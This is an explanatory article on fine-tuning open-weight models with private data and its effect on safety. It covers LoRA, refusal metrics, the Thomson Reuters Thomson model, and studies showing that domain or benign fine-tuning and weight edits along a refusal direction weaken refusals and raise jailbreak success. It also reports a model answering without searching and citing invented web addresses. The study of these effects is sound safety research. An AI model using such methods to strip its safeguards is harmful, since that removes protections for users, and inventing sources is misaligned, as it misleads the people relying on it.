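# Small and domain-adapted open models: does fine-tuning on private data change their safety?

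## What is an adapted open model?

An adapted open model is a language model that one organisation has published for download and another has trained further on its own data. A hospital, for example, might download a model from Google or Meta, train it on several years of discharge letters and run the result on its own machines, so that the letters never leave the building. This training produces a new model, which the original developer has never tested. Whether the developer's test results for the original also apply to the new model depends on what the further training changed.

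### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the matrices to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build up an answer. Everything the model learns in training is stored in its weights.

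An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter within the terms of its licence. Most developers publish the finished weights and little else. The Allen Institute for AI also released the training data and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). That makes Olmo 3 a good example of how an open-weight model is made.

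The developers first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other text. At each position, this training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. They then continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. A model with no further training is a pretrained-only model ("base model" in most papers). It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

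Instruction tuning trains a base model to answer prompts. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the team used 2,152,112 prompts with a desired answer to each, then 259,922 prompts with a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, was mixed into the first two steps rather than given its own stage. Three safety collections supplied 110,295 of the example prompts, about 5%, and roughly 10% of the preference prompts. The safety score shifted slightly even during the developer's own training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5 on the team's safety tests after the first step, 89.9 after the preference step and 87.6 after reinforcement learning, while its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 65.1 to 87.3.

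Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors, including about 47 days of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Few hospitals would pay that, so they begin with weights that someone else has trained. The released model that they adapt is called the starting model, and it can be pretrained-only or instruction-tuned.

The choice between an instruction-tuned and a pretrained-only model matters for safety, because an instruction-tuned model usually has trained refusals to lose. A pretrained-only model has no refusal training, but it may still refuse some harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated the standard view at the time, that pretrained-only models do not refuse harmful requests at all, although they already contain the internal signal that goes with refusal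 in chat models. Later tests found refusals in these models. For *base llms refuse too*, a LessWrong forum post, researchers put 100 harmful requests to three pretrained-only models and counted the replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot". The average was 48%, against 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the pretrained-only Olmo-3-7B refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and only 5.5% of harmless prompts that resemble them.

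Nobody taught these models to refuse, and the refusals seem to come partly from the pretraining text. The web now contains a great many chatbot transcripts, and developers filter their pretraining data or mix instructions into it, as the Olmo team deliberately did. This can't fully explain the refusals, since LLaMA 1 7B, which Meta pretrained on text from before ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, often by saying it didn't understand. The prompt also matters a great deal. In one test described in the discussion under *base llms refuse too*, an older model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of requests with a bare prompt and 100% when a preamble described a polite and helpful assistant. Developers can also deliberately build safe behaviour into pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a model pretrained that way complied with 11% of harmful test requests, against 44% for a standard one,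 and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a drop from 9.9% to between 1% and 3% on a different test.

A model that has only been pretrained may have picked up a habit of refusing from text, but this habit is weaker than one produced by dedicated training and is sensitive to wording. Such a model normally hasn't had dedicated training to refuse.

Not every instruction-tuned model refuses harmful requests. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to the chat version of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and it refused none of them. Google's Gemma-2 2B refused all but 1.5%. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the widely used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Measuring how adaptation changes a model's refusals therefore requires testing the starting model first.

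### Ways to use private data

An organisation can use its own documents without training a model, or it can train one in several ways. The methods differ in what data they need and what they change.

| Method | What goes in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A searchable store of documents | The prompt; the weights stay as they were |
| Continued pretraining | Large amounts of raw domain text | The weights, towards predicting that text |
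| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a desired answer | The weights, towards imitating the answers |
| Preference optimisation | Prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | The weights, towards the better answer and away from the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a rule that scores answers | The weights, towards whatever scores well |

With retrieval, a search program looks up passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the default for company documents, but warns that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it faithfully. The added text can also change how the model behaves, even though the weights stay the same. An administrator can quickly delete a document from the store, whereas *To Memorize or to Retrieve*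 (2026) notes that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using text such as case reports or contracts instead of the open web. This text need not contain any questions, answers or refusals. Supervised fine-tuning also trains next-token prediction, but on desired answers to prompts. For a prompt x and a desired answer y, it lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer, which raises the probability the model assigns to that answer.

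Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation, the loss for a pair is −log σ(β[Δ₊ − Δ₋]). Here Δ₊ is the log-probability the model gives the better answer minus the log-probability a frozen reference copy of the model gives it, Δ₋ is the same quantity for the worse answer, σ is the logistic function, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. Humans need not judge the answers. For many of its pairs, for example, the Olmo team took the better answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion.

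In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares training a model on medical data with giving it retrieved passages, holding most other things equal. It tests Gemma 3 4B and its medical adaptation, MedGemma 4B, each with and without retrieval, on the same 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

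| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

The medical training raised the score by 6.8 points, while neither effect of retrieval was statistically significant. These results come from a single benchmark that doesn't suit retrieval well, because its questions depend more on reasoning about a patient than on looking up a fact. The passages were explanations from a different exam dataset, and Buskila suggests that a model this small may struggle to read three passages and solve the problem at the same time. Retrieval could easily help more than training in a test on a company's own price list, since general medical or legal training doesn't include the prices. Many organisations would want both domain training and retrieval.

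### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning alters every weight, and it needs memory for several extra numbers per weight while it runs. Most adapters of small models use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small, often about 16, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step W' equals W and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B.

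A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. With rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. The share can be lower across a whole model because the trainer may not adapt every matrix. Paramkusham used rank 16 on the attention matrices only and trained between 0.24% and 0.41% of all weights.

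The product BA is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it to W can change all 16.8 million entries. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes. The low rank limits the change to W to at most 16 independent directions.

That restriction often does little harm to performance. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA did equally well if it was applied to all the layers with a learning rate about ten times higher. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning even rank 1 was enough, which may be because the training signal contains so little information. Roughly, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 right-or-wrong signals,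 while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million numbers to store them in. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's existing knowledge.

After training, the owner can keep the adapter as a separate small file and load it on top of the starting model, so one server can hold a single copy of the big matrices and many adapters. The owner can also add the correction to the weights permanently, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, and the model then runs at its original speed. A variant, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each.

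### What counts as small

Organisations that run models themselves mostly run small ones, but there is no agreed upper size limit for a small model. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) lists published definitions with upper limits of 5 billion, 9 billion and about 30 billion weights, and adds a class of "tiny" models below roughly 3 billion. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) mentions frameworks that set the limit at 1 billion, and others that give no number and base the definition on the needs of the task and the limits of the hardware.

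The definitions differ because most of them depend on the device the model has to run on. At the usual precision a weight takes two bytes, so a model of 3 billion weights needs 6 to 7 gigabytes and one of 8 billion needs about 16. Many phones and laptop graphics cards have 8 gigabytes, and the operating system and the text in progress use some of that, which is why the limit is sometimes set at 3 billion. Someone with a workstation will set it higher, and so will someone who stores each weight in one byte, which reduces the 8-billion model to 8 gigabytes. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on a common consumer device, and counted most models below 10 billion weights as small as of 2025. Ten billion is a sensible limit for adapted models too, because a model of that size runs on one graphics card.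 Models below that limit still vary widely in size, so findings about 1-billion models may not apply to 8-billion ones.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Researchers usually check a model's safety by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting its refusals and answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. The attack success rate is the share it answers, as judged by a given scorer. The word "attack" is slightly misleading, since in many studies the requests are plain questions with no trick.

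Suppose a tester sends a model ten harmful requests and it refuses seven. Of the other three replies, one contains working instructions, one gives sensible advice to get help, and one is gibberish. Paramkusham defines the attack success rate as one minus the refusal rate, so the attack success rate here is 30%. A scorer that looks for actual harm would count only the working instructions and report 10%. Now suppose the scorer finds refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't", and one of the seven refusals has a curly apostrophe where the search expects a straight one. The scorer would count only six refusals and report 40% for the same ten replies. This happened to Paramkusham, whose figure for the unadapted Llama 3.2 1B was 13% before correction and 8.5% after.

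Real results show the same gap. The pretrained-only Olmo-3-7B refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and gave harmful replies to 27.3%, so about one reply in six was neither a refusal nor harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate scorers for compliance and harm in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Their harm scorer is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

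Any of these numbers should be reported with the model's refusal rate on harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

### Four questions about safety

People who ask if an adapted model is safe can mean at least four different things, and refusals are only one of them. Adaptation can make a model safer in one sense and less safe in another.

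A model's "willingness" to do something is shorthand for how it tends to respond when asked. Refusal rates and attack success rates are meant to measure this tendency.

An adapted model's risk depends on what it can do as well as what it refuses to do. TinyLlama refuses nothing, but a model of 1.1 billion weights may not contain much dangerous knowledge. A far more capable model that refuses nearly everything could pose a greater risk if someone removed the refusals. Wang and colleagues urge a similar distinction, in the study of reasoning, between what a model can do and what it is likely to do.

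A model trained on discharge letters may have stored parts of them, and a user might be able to extract those parts with the right prompt. Testing the model with questions about weapons and fraud will not detect this risk.

An adapted model can also do its job unreliably. MedGemma 4B, the best of Buskila's four set-ups, got nearly half of the exam questions wrong. A clinic that trusted its answers could hurt patients even if nobody typed a harmful request.

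## How do organisations adapt open models, and what do they gain?

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters. In August 2026 it published a technical report on Thomson, a language model it built by training Alibaba's Qwen models further for legal, tax and news work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes each stage of training and gives test scores for both the original Qwen models and the company's own, so readers can see what the company gained by adapting a model instead of just downloading one.

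### The starting model

Thomson comes in two sizes. The large version began as Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights, and the small one as Qwen3.6-35B, which has 35 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The large model uses 17 billion and the small one uses 3 billion. The small Thomson therefore needs about as much computation per token as a 3-billion-weight model, but it still needs enough memory for all 35 billion weights. Its total size is well above the 10-billion-weight limit for a small language model. The company has released only the small version for download.

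The team started from instruction-tuned models. This kept the skills Alibaba had already trained into them, but it also meant the team had more skills to lose in later training. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that the company has changed the underlying model many times and will keep doing so as better ones appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control over the data Alibaba used, so the adapted model inherits any faults that data left in the weights, along with the skills.

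### Changing the model's values

The first stage changed how the model answers questions on contested political and historical topics. It aimed to make the answers follow the Public AI Constitution, an openly written set of principles that anyone may use and modify.

The team began by editing the weights directly, without training. They ran the model on prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour and on neutral prompts, and recorded its internal activations just before it began to answer. Subtracting the neutral average from the other average, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction v. The edit then shrinks the part of a weight matrix's output that lies along v:

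vᵀW' = (1 − λ)vᵀW

With λ = 1, the edited matrix's output has no component along v, and with λ = 0.5, that component is half its original size. People use the same kind of edit to stop models from refusing requests. Many edits satisfy this equation, and Chen and colleagues chose the one they estimated would change the model's other predictions least.

The next step was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Experts corrected or rewrote model answers to fit the constitution, and the original became the worse answer in each pair. Three open-weight models wrote further corrections, and a judge model removed any that refused or dodged the question. The company calls the resulting model Snowdon. Its score on a test of geopolitically contested questions rose by about 75 points out of 100, while its average accuracy on 18 general benchmarks changed by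 less than a point. Later scores show that those benchmarks missed a lot.

### Continued pretraining and forgetting

The second stage trained Snowdon on about 200 billion tokens, selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. A third of the text was the company's own material, such as case law, contracts, regulatory filings and decades of news. Another third was machine-written rewrites of that material. In one example, a court opinion full of citation strings became a short lesson with headings, questions and answers, which is closer to the text an instruction-tuned model has learned to produce. The last third was general text, mathematics and code. Kardos-Nyheim says less than 10% of the company's content has been used so far.

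The general third was there to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. A model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training only on contracts adjusts those weights to predict contracts better, even if the model gets worse at Python, because the loss doesn't measure its Python performance. Mixing in general data, which researchers call replay or rehearsal, brings Python back into training, so a change that harms it now increases the loss. The quality of the replay data also matters. In trial runs, replacing a public replay set with a more carefully selected one could raise coding scores by 5.4 points on average and a medical reading test score by 7.2.

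Forgetting doesn't always show up on the usual tests. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (*CapTrack*, 2026), most of them also at Thomson Reuters or its research partners, trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. Across the models, forgetting had no consistent relation to size. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, while preference optimisation caused less and sometimes recovered lost abilities. Models forgot even though half of the supervised training examples were general, so mixing in general data doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

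It wasn't enough for Thomson either. The team's answer was to blend the old and new weights after training:

W = (1 − m)W_before + mW_after

The share taken from the newly trained model is m. The team tried four learning rates, four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and a range of values for m, then gave each blend the same further training. The best results came from training heavily on the new text and then keeping a smaller share of the change. Those blends beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining, both in the company's field and in general ability. In *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Silverman names blending as one of the most successful methods the lab tried against forgetting.

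Plain LoRA did worse. It reduced the loss of general ability but weakened the learning of legal material about as much. Gentler learning rates and shorter training had the same drawback. After the later stages, none of these models was better on either measure than one that had never seen the 200 billion tokens, so limiting the training had cancelled the benefit of the domain text. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for LoRA. Their finding fits the Thinking Machines result that LoRA falls behind once the data exceeds the adapter's capacity, but it concerns teaching a model a large body of new text and is weak evidence about an adapter trained on a few thousand examples.

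### Training on documents and company tools

A model trained on case law still has to learn to use it to answer lawyers' questions. The team skipped a separate supervised stage and went straight to preference optimisation because of the damage that Thede and colleagues had measured.

Much of the training signal came from company documents. A model wrote a question that could be answered from a document, and several models then tried to answer it, most without seeing the document. A judge that could see the document picked a better and a worse answer. This round of training also included general and safety examples. It raised multilingual scores by 9.1% and reasoning scores by 5.1%, but lowered coding scores by 2.9% and writing scores by 3.3%.

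When a question called for a search of the Reuters archive, the unmodified large Qwen model answered without searching 81.4% of the time. A typical report written this way cited about seven web addresses, all invented. After the first round of preference training, the model skipped the search 14.0% of the time. A second round focused on research tools, using pairs in which the better reply started a search and the worse one answered from memory.

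During reinforcement learning, the model then carried out whole research tasks with the company's search tools, for up to an hour each. Other models graded the reports against checklists written by lawyers, and programs checked that the cited cases existed. One reward was based on how well each claim matched its cited source. A supported claim earned 1 point, a partly supported one 0.5, a claim with no citation 0.1, one with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and a contradicted claim nothing. During the small model's training, the share of supported claims rose from about 47% to 65%, and the share of uncited claims fell from 13% to 1%. The share of claims contradicted by their cited sources hardly changed.

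### Two very different costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of the large model's final training run at under $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million they give for the whole programme. The figure for the final run covers three weeks of graphics processor use. The total also includes staff, experiments, infrastructure, outside partners and payments to experts, and it covers more than the three months it took to develop these models.

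The processor counts and running times in the report show where the machine time went.

| Stage (large model) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Changing values | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | about 36,300 |
| Preference optimisation | about 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, with graders | about 50,500 |

An organisation that wanted only to change the model's values could have repeated that stage very cheaply. To repeat all of Thomson, it would need more than just $450,000 and a copy of the recipe. Kardos-Nyheim describes partner-level lawyers working full-time for months on checklists for the hardest research questions, and qualified lawyers spending thousands of hours choosing between answers. He says the binding constraint is documents and people who can recognise a correct answer, rather than compute. A company with 175 years of legal and news archives has an interest in that being true,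 but the two cost figures support it.

### What improved and what got worse

The table compares the large model at three points. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon (values changed) | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
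| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |

The overall gain of 5.5 points puts Thomson above Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.0) and one point below Claude Opus 4.8 (79.5) on the company's own selection of tests. More than half of the gain comes from two categories, political neutrality and long documents. Without them, the gain is 2.9 points. Nearly all of the long-document improvement appears after a change to the model's political values, which shouldn't teach it to read long documents. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 in the same category. Something in the test set-up may have lowered the large Qwen model's score.

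The legal gains look more reliable. Thomson gained 15 points on the Harvey test, in which models do long pieces of legal work and which an outside legal AI company created. Its score on a test of cleaning up contracts rose from 40.9 to 56.3, but its score on a multiple-choice law exam barely changed, from 83.5 to 82.9. Training on legal work seems to have improved how well the model does legal tasks more than how well it recalls the law.

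The losses were mostly in computing. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Thomson's score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. That could matter to a law firm too, since agents often work by writing and running code.

Some of the company's advertised advantage comes from its databases. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of Thomson's claims in legal research reports were supported by their cited sources, compared with 65% and 68% for leading models that searched the open web. But when Chen and colleagues gave the Qwen model without the added training the same research tools as Thomson, it scored 85%. The training raised the reports' completeness score from 82% to 87% but left citation accuracy about the same.

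The company also had 35 attorney editors compare answers to 3,035 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred Thomson, with its legal and news databases, in 53% to 62% of comparisons with five OpenAI and Anthropic models that had web search, and preferred the rival in 29% to 33%. The editors found Thomson's legal answers more complete, but its legal soundness differed little from its rivals', ranging from 1.2 points worse to 2.4 points better. Tools alone don't explain the preference, because on legal questions the full system and the Thomson model on its own were about even, at 41% to 40%.

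### The safety scores

The final Thomson model was slightly less safe than the Qwen model it came from, though an intermediate version was much less safe. The team ran 11,167 test cases covering harmful requests, privacy, invented facts and attempts to override instructions. The pass rates below are with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
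| All cases | 93.6% | 78.8% | 90.2% |
| Harmful content and misuse | 90.6% | 76.2% | 87.5% |
| Information reliability | 92.2% | 69.4% | 86.4% |

Snowdon's failures more than tripled, from 6.4% of cases to 21.2%. In their section on changing the model's values, Chen and colleagues report a drop of only 0.8 percentage points in refusals of unsafe requests, but that figure comes from a different, narrower test. The wider suite includes disguised requests and questions that invite made-up facts. This can't fully explain the gap, because Snowdon also lost 14 points on harmful content alone. One possible cause is the preference data, which excluded corrected answers that refused. The small model went through a similar process and lost only 1.5 points in the wider tests, so changing a model's values doesn't have to reduce its safety this much.

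The later stages, which included safety examples and rewards for safe answers, recovered most of the loss. With reasoning switched on, Thomson passed 93.4% of cases and Qwen passed 95.9%. A single model graded every answer, nobody checked its grades against human judgement, and the test suite left out attacks that adapt to the tested model's replies.

The decline doesn't show in the company's average score for "safety and values", which rose from 71.4 to 83.6 entirely because political neutrality went up by 46 points. The other two parts of the average fell, the adversarial tests by 2.5 points and a measure of robustness by 6.4. Half of the robustness measure tests whether a model will write an argument that relies on an overruled case when a user tells it to. If the measure is a plain average of its two halves, Thomson's score on that test fell from about 81 to 63, which is a serious weakness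 in a legal model.

### Would a smaller model do?

Few organisations could run a model of 397 billion weights, let alone train one. NVIDIA researchers made the best-known case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools to finish a task. Most of the model's steps are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing the next tool. A small model trained for these steps could handle them and leave the rare hard ones to a large model. The researchers estimated that serving a 7-billion-weight model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also discussed two objections. Larger models understand language better in general, which can matter even in a narrow task. A provider also keeps its hardware busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers, while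 a company's own machine may sit idle most of the night.

Thomson's small version gives some support to the first half of the case. It averaged 74.6 across the same 24 categories, while the unmodified Qwen model with eleven times as many weights averaged 73.0. Opus 4.8 scored higher than both. On legal work, Thomson's small version scored 75.2, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 at 75.3. Within law and tax, it improved most over its starting model on questions written by legal experts, from 82.6 to 90.2, and on tax research, from 68.0 to 78.6.

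The choice of starting model can matter as much as the training. Thomson Reuters lists results on seven public legal benchmarks on the download page for its small Thomson model. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which Thomson Reuters had not adapted for legal work, beat the small Thomson on four of them, including a bar exam (88.8 to 83.4) and a law-school exam (87.4 to 72.2). Thomson did much better on the Harvey agent tasks (73.4 to 30.2). Training may also have improved the small model less than reported. Chen and colleagues state that its average on the seven benchmarks rose from 54.6 to 63.5, but the scores they print for the starting model average 61.1, which makes the gain about 2 points instead of 9.

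Instead of training a model, an organisation can run an existing one several times per question. On four groups of tests, Chen and colleagues had the original large Qwen model write three answers and then combine them into one, at roughly four times the usual cost. Its average score rose from 65.1 to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. Paying once for training is clearly cheaper for a company with millions of documents to process, but the extra answers may be better value for one with a few hundred difficult questions a month.

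The savings from self-hosting can be modest. Thomson Reuters runs several open-weight models on its own serving system, which has handled more than 40 million requests since April 2026. For one of them, GLM-5.2, self-hosting cost 19.7% less than buying the same model from outside providers. Chen and colleagues accept that a managed service arguably costs less in total once engineering time is included, but they give control as a reason to self-host anyway. An organisation that hosts its own model decides when the model changes and can stop sensitive requests from leaving a country. It doesn't need to own the hardware to work in house. Thomson Reuters trained on processors rented from several cloud companies.

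### Other companies, and how common this is

Other companies have used parts of the same recipe at very different scales. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by continuing to pretrain Kimi K2.5, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then applying reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cisco's security model is closer to what an ordinary organisation could run, because it is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one graphics card. Cisco continued pretraining that model on security text and reported in 2025 that the result matched Llama 3.1 70B on some security tasks. This is a narrower claim than Thomson's, and the case for small models depends on results of this kind.

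These are technology and information companies with research teams, so they are weak evidence of what a typical business does. In August 2026, the trade press still described open-weight models as far from the norm in enterprises, and adapting one takes more work than using it as released. Thomson entered production only that month, starting with high-volume document review in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel. The small version's download page showed 2,286 downloads over a month, which includes anyone who was just curious.

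## Does training on harmless domain data weaken a model's refusals?

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a single pass through public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after training, they sent the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

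| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama 2 the team used the officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the result. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. More passes through the data did not always do so, possibly because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most likely to get through. Training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Ten harmful examples, shown five times each, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8%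 to 88.8%.

Alpaca and Dolly aren't domain data, though. They train a model to follow a wide range of instructions, which a folder of radiology reports or contracts doesn't do. Both 2023 models are also old. Later researchers have tested medical, legal and financial training directly, and their results range from a model that lost most of its refusals to models that became safer.

### What Cisco's "22 times" means

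Researchers at Cisco, which sells a service for testing AI models, compared Llama-2-7B with three AdaptLLM models that a Microsoft team had adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. They sent each model 250 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals) and rated the replies from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The original model's replies scored above 1 on 1.6% of the prompts, compared with 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6% for the adapted models.

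Cisco's summary is that the adapted models were over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response. That number is a ratio of odds. Out of 250 replies, 1.6% is 4 and 26.4% is 66. The odds of a harmful reply are the harmful replies divided by the others, so they are 4/246 for the original and 66/184 for the adapted model:

(66/184) ÷ (4/246) ≈ 22

Most people would understand "times more likely" as a ratio of rates, which is smaller:

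(66/250) ÷ (4/250) = 16.5

For the model with the highest rate, the ratio of the two rates is 17.25, so "about 17 times as likely" is accurate. Later in the same post, Cisco does refer to "greater odds". The ratio of odds nearly equals the ratio of rates when both rates are low, but the two ratios differ more as one of the rates grows.

Both ratios also depend heavily on the original model's four harmful replies. If it had given eight, the ratio of rates would have been about 8 instead of 17. The difference of about 25 percentage points is the better number to remember because it would hardly have changed.

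The cause of the difference is less clear, because Cisco may not have compared the adapted models with the exact model they started from. Meta released Llama-2-7B in a pretrained-only version and a chat version, and Cisco doesn't specify which it used as the control. The control's very low score and Cisco's remark that it had strong guardrails suggest it was the chat version. Cisco also calls the adapted models "chat models", which suggests that they started from the chat version too. But the training recipe Cisco quotes is for a different model, LLaMA-7B, which the Microsoft team trained further on domain text rewritten as reading-comprehension exercises and mixed with general instructions.

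If the adapted models started from the chat version, domain training raised their share of harmful replies from almost none to about a quarter. If they started from pretrained-only weights, they never had the control's safety training, and the 25-point gap reflects that. Cisco's description fits either case. The result is still useful for choosing between these models, because the adapted ones were much easier to jailbreak, but not knowing their starting point makes it weaker evidence about how domain training affects refusals.

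### A much smaller effect in three small models

Paramkusham avoided this problem by testing each model before and after adapting it. The experiment's 216 runs covered every combination of three chat models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights, three domains, two versions of the training data, four training methods and three random seeds. The healthcare data consisted of medical exam questions and yes-no-maybe questions about research papers. In the legal examples, the model had to pick the correct holding of a case or find a clause in a contract. The finance data consisted of open questions and sentences to label by sentiment.

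TinyLlama did not refuse harmful requests before training, so the next table shows only the other two models. It gives their attack success rates on the 200 harmful requests before and after plain LoRA training. The rates after training are averages over the three seeds.

| Model and domain | Before | After, clean data | After, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 1.5% | 11.8% | 7.0% |
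| Gemma-2 2B, legal | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 8.5% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | 8.5% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 8.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by 3.3 percentage points on average, or six or seven more answers out of 200. The largest rise, for Gemma on healthcare, was nearly eightfold, or about ten percentage points, so it can seem alarming or modest depending on which figure is reported.

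In the perturbed data, about 60% of examples contained a misleading statement, and many of those also had shuffled options, a wrong label or a sentence contradicting the right answer. These changes made no consistent difference to refusals.

Paramkusham also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that language models often answer fluently but wrongly. Gemma's score started at 53.1 and fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after healthcare or finance training. Llama's rose by about 2 points after legal or finance training and fell by about 2 after healthcare training. TinyLlama's changed by 2 points or less. Truthfulness and refusals don't reliably change together. Legal training, for example, made Llama slightly more truthful but barely changed its refusals.

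For that last case, an earlier version of the paper reported that legal training had pushed Llama's attack success rate to 70.2%. That figure came from the same curly-apostrophe error. The adapted model was still refusing, and the corrected rate is 10.2%. The revised paper still prints the old conclusion, with the wrong number, after the new one.

The other three training methods were meant to protect the refusals, but none lowered the attack success rate of Gemma and Llama on average. All three used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better of two answers.

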